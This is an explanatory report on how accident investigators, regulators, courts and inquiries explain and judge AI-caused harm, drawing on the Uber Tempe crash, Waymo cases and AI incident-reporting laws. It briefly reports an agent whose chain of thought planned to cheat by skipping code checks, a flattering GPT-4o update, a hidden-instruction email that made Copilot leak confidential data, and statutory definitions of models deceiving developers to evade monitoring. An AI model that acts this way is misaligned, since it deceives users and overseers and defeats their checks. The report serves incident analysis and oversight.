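# How institutions explain and judge harm caused by AI systems

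## What is being asked when an AI system causes harm?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and an AI office assistant sending private files to a stranger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development still described the term as "emerging" in 2024, and that definitions differ on whether a near miss counts. Laws use narrower definitions for the incidents that companies must report.

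After a serious incident, several bodies may start work at the same time: accident investigators, regulators, courts, public inquiries, the company that built the system and, since 2026, outside research groups. They all ask what went wrong, but they mean different things by that question.

### Three questions

When an AI system causes harm, people ask what happened, why it happened, and who must answer for it. Answering the first question requires a record of which system did what, when, whom it harmed, and how. The second requires identifying the causes. The third requires judging, under a legal or moral rule, whether a person or organisation fell short of what they owed to others.

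How an AI system caused harm and who is liable for it are separate questions. Two companies might run the same faulty software and cause the same injury in the same way, but a court could well treat them differently if only one had ignored a warning. A court can also decide who is liable without knowing the cause. In many legal systems, for example, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does, whatever made it attack.

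In ordinary speech, and sometimes in official practice, people combine the question of what caused a harm with the question of who is to blame. *Public inquiries*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, lists the questions that the barrister Jason Beer, a leading authority on such inquiries, assigns to them, including "Why did it happen and who is to blame?" The National Transportation Safety Board (2021), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, separates the two in its rules. Its investigators determine probable causes, and their purpose does not include deciding rights, liabilities or blame.

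In the UK, the *Inquiries Act 2005* bars an inquiry panel from ruling on civil or criminal liability but allows it to report facts from which readers may infer liability. A panel may therefore write that a manager read a safety warning and did not act on it, but not that the manager was legally negligent. According to the official notes on the Act, however, there is often a strong feeling after a controversial event that an inquiry should say who is to blame.

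In the Post Office Horizon affair, different bodies took up these questions over many years. The Post Office prosecuted British sub-postmasters over shortfalls that its Horizon accounting software had wrongly reported. Horizon was ordinary software that used no machine learning. In *Public inquiries*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, Williams (2026) recounts how a group action by sub-postmasters in the civil courts eventually forced the government to open an inquiry. A police investigation of 53 people was still running in May 2026, when its commander warned that it might take five years to complete.

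### Four levels of explanation

When an AI system causes harm, the question "Why did it happen?" has more than one correct answer. In an invented case, a delivery robot, a wheeled box about the size of a suitcase, is travelling along a pavement on a wet evening. A parked van blocks its way, so the robot turns into the cycle lane. A cyclist in a rain cape rides into it and breaks her collarbone.

One explanation gives the chain of events. The van blocked the pavement, the robot left it, and the wet road lengthened the cyclist's braking distance. Investigators can reconstruct these events from camera footage, position data and witnesses, much as they would for a collision between two cars.

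Another explanation describes the system's processing at the time. The cyclist was riding at 6 metres a second and was 18 metres, or three seconds, from the spot where the robot would enter the lane. The robot's camera had her in view, but its software classed the caped figure as a pedestrian, assigned her a walking speed of 1.5 metres a second, and calculated that she was twelve seconds away, longer than the five seconds the robot needed to get round the van.

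The software's training and design further explain this processing. The software had learned to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians using video from a dry city where hardly anyone rode in a cape. Its designers had also based an object's expected speed on its class, when they could have had the software measure the speed from one camera image to the next.

The last explanation is about the organisation's decisions. The company expanded into a rainy city without collecting footage there. Six weeks before the collision, a tester had reported trouble with capes, and managers put off the repair until after the launch.

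All four accounts are true, and they fit together. The managers' decision left the gap in the footage, the gap led to the misclassification, and the misclassification sent the robot into the lane. If any one of these had been different, the cyclist would probably have got home safely. An engineer who reports that the software misread the cape therefore does not contradict a colleague who reports that management ignored the tester. The accounts suggest different remedies: a parking patrol, a rule that the robot stops when its classification is uncertain, new footage, and a right for testers to hold up a launch.

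Investigators in other fields already sort causes in a similar way. One aviation scheme for analysing human error distinguishes unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI. They look for contextual factors such as a malicious web page, "cognitive errors" such as overlooking an input, and system factors such as flawed training data. They use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in what the system does, without claiming that it has a human-like mind. Their scheme has no separate category for the organisation, so in the robot case it would capture the missing footage more readily than the tester's shelved report.

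The four explanations do not settle who is responsible for the cyclist's broken collarbone. The van's driver, the managers, the designers and the city that licensed the robots all played a part in causing it, and choosing among them requires a rule about what each owed the cyclist. Some philosophers argue that for certain harms caused by learning machines, no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. They call this problem the responsibility gap.

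### Why the makers often cannot give the reason

In a conventional program, an engineer writes the rules. If the robot's code contained the instruction "stop when an object in the lane is closer than 20 metres", an investigator could find the line, check whether it ran, and ask who wrote it.

An AI system's ability to recognise a cyclist comes from machine learning, not from a line of code written for that purpose. Developers feed images to a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Whenever the network gives a wrong answer, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights. After enough adjustments, errors become rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and the deeper ones whole faces or objects, though no programmer put those features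 there. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sum up the developers' position: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Developers can inspect every weight in an AI model and still not know why it produced a particular output. Large general-purpose models contain billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers, and information about any one thing is spread across many of them. Researchers therefore often cannot trace how an input led to an output, and the techniques that attempt this rest on major simplifying assumptions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges.

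Good test results do not fill the gap because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models can give identical outputs through very different computations, one of them relying on a brittle shortcut. The robot's software, for example, might have recognised cyclists by their moving legs. Test footage would not have exposed this if none of the cyclists wore capes.

Explaining a model's processing also requires different evidence from explaining its training. Some researchers intervene on a model's internal activity to see which parts produce a behaviour. Others search for the training examples that most influenced the behaviour. Barez and colleagues observe that many of these search methods do not examine the model's internal computation at all.

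A developer may be unable to say with confidence why its system behaved badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users. The company tentatively explained, in a statement that Ezell and colleagues quote, that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" when combined. The cause can be much quicker to find when it lies in a part of the system that people wrote in plain language. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI could point to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words.

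### Language models and agents

Many recent incidents involve language models. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer or that prove correct. The model produces text piece by piece, usually with an element of chance, so the same request can bring different results on different runs. This variability is a serious obstacle for investigators. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis of one autonomous system that identified it as a fundamental limit on reconstructing events.

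An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most current agents consist of a language model and software, which developers call scaffolding, that passes information between the model and its tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent.

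Suppose the delivery company had such an agent in its dispatch office. The agent receives an alert about the van, looks up a map, checks the delivery deadline, and sends the robot a new route through the cycle lane. The transcript of this run records the inputs, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Many models now produce this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. Here it might include the sentence "The lane is usually empty at this hour and the parcel is late."

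An investigator should treat the sentence about the empty lane as a hypothesis about why the system acted, and test it. A chain of thought can be revealing. Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. They also warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that led to the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise treats such reasoning as an incomplete representation that can still help explain how a model reached its answer if readers interpret it with care.

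Without the transcript, even a hypothesis about why an AI system failed is hard to check. In 2025, security researchers discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The right repair depends on whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Public notices described the attack, but Ezell and colleagues explain that outsiders could not tell which of these had happened.

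### Who investigates and who decides

The bodies that take up these questions differ in what they can demand and in their standard of proof, which is how certain they must be before accepting a claim as fact. The table describes typical arrangements, mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Body | Purpose | Powers | Standard of proof | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigator | Find causes and prevent a recurrence | Enter sites, take wreckage and records, compel witnesses | No courtroom standard; names the probable cause or causes | Report and safety recommendations |
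| Regulator | Enforce rules and reduce risk | Depend on the statute; often include demanding information, ordering changes and imposing fines | Depends on the statute and the measure | Orders, penalties, guidance |
| Court | Decide liability or guilt | Compel evidence, impose remedies or punishment | Civil cases: more likely than not; criminal cases: beyond reasonable doubt | Judgment, with damages, an order or a sentence |
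| Public inquiry | Establish the facts of a matter of public concern and draw lessons | Compel testimony and documents, if it has a statutory basis | The chair's choice, commonly more likely than not | Public report, usually with recommendations |
| Company | Repair its product and manage its own exposure | Full access to its own systems and staff | None fixed | Internal analysis, which it may or may not publish |
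| Outside research group | Explain the system's behaviour independently | None; depends on public material or the company's consent | Scientific norms | Published study |

The chair of a British public inquiry can largely choose the standard of proof. In *Direction 1*, Lord Brodie (2021), chair of the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry, adopted the civil courts' test, the balance of probabilities, but kept the freedom to express a conclusion with a different degree of certainty. According to the law blogger obiterj (2010), the inquiry into the Bloody Sunday shootings in Northern Ireland declined to apply the criminal standard and chose to state how confident it was in each conclusion. Stating confidence this way suits causal questions about AI systems, where the evidence may be strong on what happened but weak on how the system processed information. A civil court has less freedom to do this because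 it must eventually find for one side.

Inquiries and incident reports also differ in speed. Inquiries launched since 1990 and now complete took just over three years on average, according to the Institute for Government. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company has between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, as Sidhu and colleagues set out. A first report written that quickly can describe the events and perhaps a likely cause, so the European Commission's draft form leaves definitive root causes to a later, final report.

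The company usually has the best evidence, because it holds the transcripts, the training records and the model itself. It also has the most to lose from publishing what it finds. Ezell and colleagues judge that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best available methods of causal analysis. Outsiders who want to check a company's account need its cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

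## How do accident investigators find causes, and why do they not assign blame?

Many countries have a permanent body for investigating accidents, separate from the police, the courts and the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers aviation, shipping, railways, roads and pipelines. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an investigation may have to examine the regulators, according to Airways' *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work*.

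### From launch to recommendations

After the NTSB learns of an accident, its managers decide whether to launch an investigation. Investigators usually travel to the site, while colleagues collect logs and maintenance records and conduct interviews. The NTSB does not investigate crimes. If an event turns out to be a crime, the local police or the FBI takes the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

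The NTSB is too small to do all this alone. *Fly By*, by journalists at the Arnolt Center, reports that it has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. The agency therefore invites organisations with technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer and the operator, to help gather facts under its supervision. It calls this the party system. A major air crash investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from up to a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

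A manufacturer that helps to investigate its own product has a conflict of interest. According to the encyclopedia article *National Transportation Safety Board*, the research organisation RAND studied the party system and concluded that such conflicts could sometimes threaten the integrity of an investigation. The same article notes that lawyers and insurance investigators may not take part. The NTSB can also expel a party. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published crash information that the Board had not yet checked.

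Each group of specialists writes a factual report, and the NTSB publishes these reports in a docket, a public file on the accident. According to Business Jet Traveler, the documents contain no conclusions about the cause at this stage. NTSB staff wrote one such report, the 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report*, on the self-driving car in the Tempe crash. Outsiders can use the docket to check the final report against the evidence.

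NTSB staff then analyse the evidence. The parties may not take part, but they may propose findings in writing, according to a US Coast Guard instruction on working with the agency. The staff draft a report that includes a probable cause, which is what most likely produced the accident. (The term is unrelated to the "probable cause" that American police need to make an arrest.) In major cases the Board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause and on any changes to the draft, according to the NTSB (2024).

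The report usually ends with safety recommendations to companies, regulators or states. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt them, so its staff track each one and press the recipients to act. The whole process usually takes 12 to 24 months.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system was approaching at about 45 miles per hour. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

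The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software computed in the last seconds before the crash. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its class and past positions.

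| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
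| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but two design choices kept the software from predicting that she would walk into the car's path. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could have predicted such a crossing only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

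By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash and needed about 42 metres to stop within the braking limits that Uber had set. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room.

The suppressed braking was a separate design choice. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. An emergency meant that avoiding the collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to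 make a collision less severe. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, and at the 0.92 g that Tempe police measured as its braking ability, it could have stopped in about 21. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so hard braking might not have prevented the impact, but the car would have hit her at a much lower speed.

Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off because the companies considered the two systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

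The operator was the remaining safeguard. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the system's control tablet. But the tablet's records showed she had not used it for the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed she was streaming a television show. Video showed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including almost all of the last six seconds. She had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

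Uber had done little to counter this tendency. It had no formal safety plan or standalone safety division, and it had cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. It could review video of its operators but rarely did.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

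This ranking involved judgement as well as evidence. An attentive operator would probably have prevented or softened the crash, but so would a design that kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on. The probable cause focused on the operator, but all six recommendations went to organisations. Among other things, the NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and asked Uber to finish its safety management system.

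### Three models of how accidents happen

The causes investigators find depend partly on their model of an accident. One model is the fault tree, which engineers at Bell Laboratories developed for missile systems in the early 1960s. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works down through the events that could produce it, joining them with "and" where all must occur and "or" where any one is enough. A fault tree of the Tempe crash would use "and", because the crash required the software to fail, the operator to fail and Volvo's automatic emergency braking to be off.

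Investigators can attach probabilities to such a tree. Suppose the software misses one crossing pedestrian in 100, and the operator misses one in 100 of those. If the failures are independent, the car will hit one crossing pedestrian in 10,000. If the operator looks down 34 percent of the time and misses everything that happens meanwhile, the figure rises to about one in 300. The failures are also probably not independent, since people watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable.

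Fault trees suit equipment whose parts break at known rates. A learned driving system can do harm with no broken part, and its error rate changes with the lighting, the streets and what people wear. An investigator using a fault tree would therefore need to know how often the software fails in conditions like those in the accident, which an average over all test drives would not show.

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, such as an operator looking at her phone, from latent conditions that may have existed for years, such as a company's habit of not checking its operators. In a machine-learning system, an investigator would look for gaps in the training data and ask whether the defences were separate. A second AI model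 that checks the first adds little protection if both learned from the same footage and miss the same things.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that explaining accidents as chains of failures leaves out those in which every part works as designed. She treats safety as a problem of control. Each controller, whether a program, a driver or a regulator, acts on a model of what it controls, and accidents happen when that model is wrong or the controller lacks the feedback to correct it. In Tempe, the software modelled Herzberg as stationary or moving along the next lane, the operator assumed that the car would cope, and Uber assumed that the operator was watching. Arizona had no application process that would have let it test Uber's assumptions.

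Leveson's approach fits Tempe well because the sensors and software reported no failures. It is harder to apply inside a neural network. The Tempe investigators could identify the rule that discarded tracking history because engineers had written it, but would need experiments to find out what a network had learned from examples.

### What prosecutors did with the same facts

Tempe police ran their own investigation. The local county attorney had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so he passed the decision on charging the company to prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, those prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

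In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. No trial court ruled on how to divide responsibility between Vasquez and Uber.

Investigators could name many weaknesses and recommend a fix for each, but prosecutors needed a defendant whose conduct met the definition of a crime and whose guilt they could prove beyond reasonable doubt. Looking at a phone while in charge of a car meets those requirements more easily than a poor safety culture, which results from decisions by many people.

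### The no-blame rule and the evidence for it

International aviation law requires accident investigations to be separate from proceedings that assign blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex also restricts the release of records such as witness statements and cockpit recordings.

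American law protects the NTSB's reports more narrowly. The statute on govinfo, the US government's online library of official documents, bars the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. This covers the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. Federal regulations in the eCFR, their online edition, distinguish these determinations from investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. The statute does not mention criminal trials.

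The main argument for no-blame investigation is that people who fear punishment or a lawsuit will keep quiet, and investigators will then miss the causes. Evidence from aviation supports the first part. In 2001 Denmark let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without penalty, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. An increase in mistakes could hardly explain such a large rise, so controllers must have left most mistakes unreported before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment may account for only part of the rise. The increase also does not prove that flying became safer.

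The evidence is thinner for AI companies. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, hoping that companies would contribute their own cases. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) reports that after eight years this has largely not happened. He blames liability law, because a company that records how its product hurt someone creates a document that the victim's lawyers can demand in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. He cites a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. He adds that companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

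McGregor's account is based on long experience, but he did not measure how much companies withhold, nor did he test other explanations, such as a wish to avoid bad publicity. He proposes a "blameless safety culture" like aviation's and advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability.

Copying the American statute would not remove the fear he describes. The statute keeps the Board's conclusions out of a damages trial, but a plaintiff can still demand the company's own emails and test results. A law that protected those documents would encourage candour, but it would hurt victims much more than the American statute does, because they might be unable to prove their case without the documents.

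### Does no-blame investigation shield the powerful?

Critics can point to companies that have used the existing rule to their advantage. In 1989 a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, after an engine made by General Electric broke apart. Survivors and bereaved families wanted to use the NTSB's report at trial, but United and General Electric asked the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to exclude it (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, 1991). Another federal court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. When a report is excluded, families with little money may have to pay experts to establish again what a public agency has already found.

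The rule can be defended even here, because if the probable cause could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, every party would have a reason to fight over its wording, and companies would help investigators less freely. Plaintiffs can still use the factual reports and call their own experts. In Tempe, Uber faced no criminal charges, but the no-blame investigation produced a detailed public record of the company's failings.

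Safety specialists also answer the objection with "just culture", an idea Reason helped to popularise. Its supporters oppose both punishing every error and excusing everything. Under the European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting in aviation, staff should not be punished for acts that match their experience and training, but this does not protect gross negligence or wilful violations. One common test is whether someone with the same training might well have done the same in that situation.

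That test is hard to apply to the Vasquez case. Streaming a show while supervising a test car looks like a plain violation of the job's central duty. But an employer should expect many people's attention to drift when they work alone in a car, on a loop they have driven dozens of times, and are seldom checked on. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that the important question is who gets to draw the line between an honest mistake and an offence. If managers draw it, they can treat an organisational failure as one employee's misconduct.

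A just culture therefore answers only part of the objection. It protects front-line staff who speak up and still allows punishment for serious wrongdoing. It offers much less guidance about executives who approve a risky design, so a no-blame investigation still needs regulators and courts alongside it, with their own powers.

### Recent American cases and Britain's new inspectors

The NTSB has found the same problem of inattentive supervision in ordinary cars. In March 2026 it reported on two crashes from 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers had relied too heavily on the system, and that the system did not monitor their attention effectively. It also found that no federal rule required such systems to record crash data.

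With driverless cars, the question of blame shifts to people outside the vehicle. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A report that blamed the assistant would leave out why the car needed remote help, what the assistant could see, and why the software relied on the answer when images from the car's cameras could have shown it was wrong.

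Waymo had already issued a software recall for this problem in December 2025. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB went on to examine another Austin case, from 25 March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to be thorough but to take 12 to 24 months. A company may change its software many times in that period, so the findings may describe a system no longer on the road.

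The NTSB is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl ran out from between stopped cars near a school, and a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her. She had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Investigators have not yet determined whether a slower approach would have been reasonable with children leaving cars nearby.

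In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles per hour and killed a person inside. According to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) drew a conclusion about blame from these facts, though the NTSB had not yet determined a cause. The data make it unlikely that the software set that speed, but they don't establish why the driver pressed the pedal or whether the car should have prevented acceleration towards a house. Tesla is a party to this investigation, although the NTSB expelled it from the Mountain View investigation in 2018.

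Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for specialist inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles. That purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. The government has proposed modelling the inspectors on the existing accident investigation branches for air, rail and sea, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *Beyond the green light*.

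The inspectors have not yet begun work. In December 2025, the government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* asked for evidence on how they should operate. The law firm CMS expects the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027, according to its article *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The inspectors' remit will cover only authorised vehicles on the road, not harm from a chatbot or an office agent. Researchers have proposed separate investigation boards for those systems.

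## What can regulators compel, and what do they conclude?

Accident investigators cover only some AI systems, mainly those in vehicles. When a chatbot, a hiring tool or an office agent causes harm, a regulator is often the first public body with legal power over the company. Regulators enforce rules, so they study causes only as far as they need to decide whether the company broke one.

### From a report to a remedy

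A case usually starts with a complaint from the public, a news story or a report that the company had to file. The regulator then demands information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, can order a company to hand over documents, answer written questions and send people to testify. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the order.

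The European Union's AI Act gives authorities further powers over "high-risk" systems, which face stricter rules because of what people use them for. The list in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes systems that filter job applications, score creditworthiness or dispatch ambulances. Once the rules for these systems apply, authorities will be able to demand their technical documentation and training data, as well as the source code if documents and tests don't show whether a system complies.

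The regulator next compares the evidence with the rule. If it finds a breach, it may impose a fine, order changes or suspend a permit, though in some systems it must first persuade a court. In many cases the company settles before that point, often without admitting fault, and the public may never see most of the evidence.

A regulator can prove a breach without establishing why the system behaved as it did. Under American law, a business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Neither test refers to a product's inner workings. To show that an AI company deceived its customers, the FTC could compare the company's public promises about safeguards with its internal records.

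In a 2023 case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, the FTC alleged that the company's facial recognition system had produced thousands of false matches with suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC's case rested on precautions that Rite Aid had not taken, such as testing the system's accuracy and training staff to expect mistakes. The agency pointed to poor-quality photographs, among other things, but it did not have to show how the software confused one face with another. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

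In the invented case of the delivery robot, a regulator could likewise penalise the company for launching after a tester had reported trouble with capes. It could do so using the tester's message and the launch date, without examining the software. Such a case is quicker to prove, but the remedy may not fix the fault. If the regulator orders more testing and the company tests in another dry city, the robot will still misjudge cyclists in the rain.

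### What companies must report

The AI Act and three American state laws require companies to report certain AI incidents. Article 73 of the Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems. As Sidhu and colleagues observe, the definition rests mainly on harm that has happened, so it leaves out near misses. The provider, the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, must report an incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The provider therefore has to judge whether its system contributed to the harm, but not why the system went wrong.

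The American laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. California's law, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and death or injury results;
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon;
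- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York copied this definition in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois did the same in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

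| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California |
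| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
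| Maximum penalty | Member states set penalties; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching related provider duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Applies in form, but the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
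| Finding of cause | Not needed to report; the provider must investigate afterwards | Not required | Not required | Not required |

All three states also give a developer 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The European duty has little practical effect so far. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that summer postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed by use, such as hiring tools. For AI in certain products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, it is unclear which companies Article 73 binds.

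The European Commission (2025) mentions in its draft guidance on Article 73 that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so this duty applies to the companies behind the leading chatbots well before Article 73 applies to the makers of hiring tools.

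None of the four laws makes a company find the cause before it reports. In California, a developer has to report only the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. New York's list is the same, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes matching contents for Illinois. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of the largest developers. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so they may expose weak controls without explaining any particular incident.

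Article 73 goes furthest in requiring companies to investigate causes. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a company might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong by repairing the model. The Article does not expressly require the provider to identify a root cause, although the Commission's draft form has a place for one in the final report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission had not published its final guidance by late July 2026. Authorities must act within seven days of receiving a report, which will often be before anyone knows the cause.

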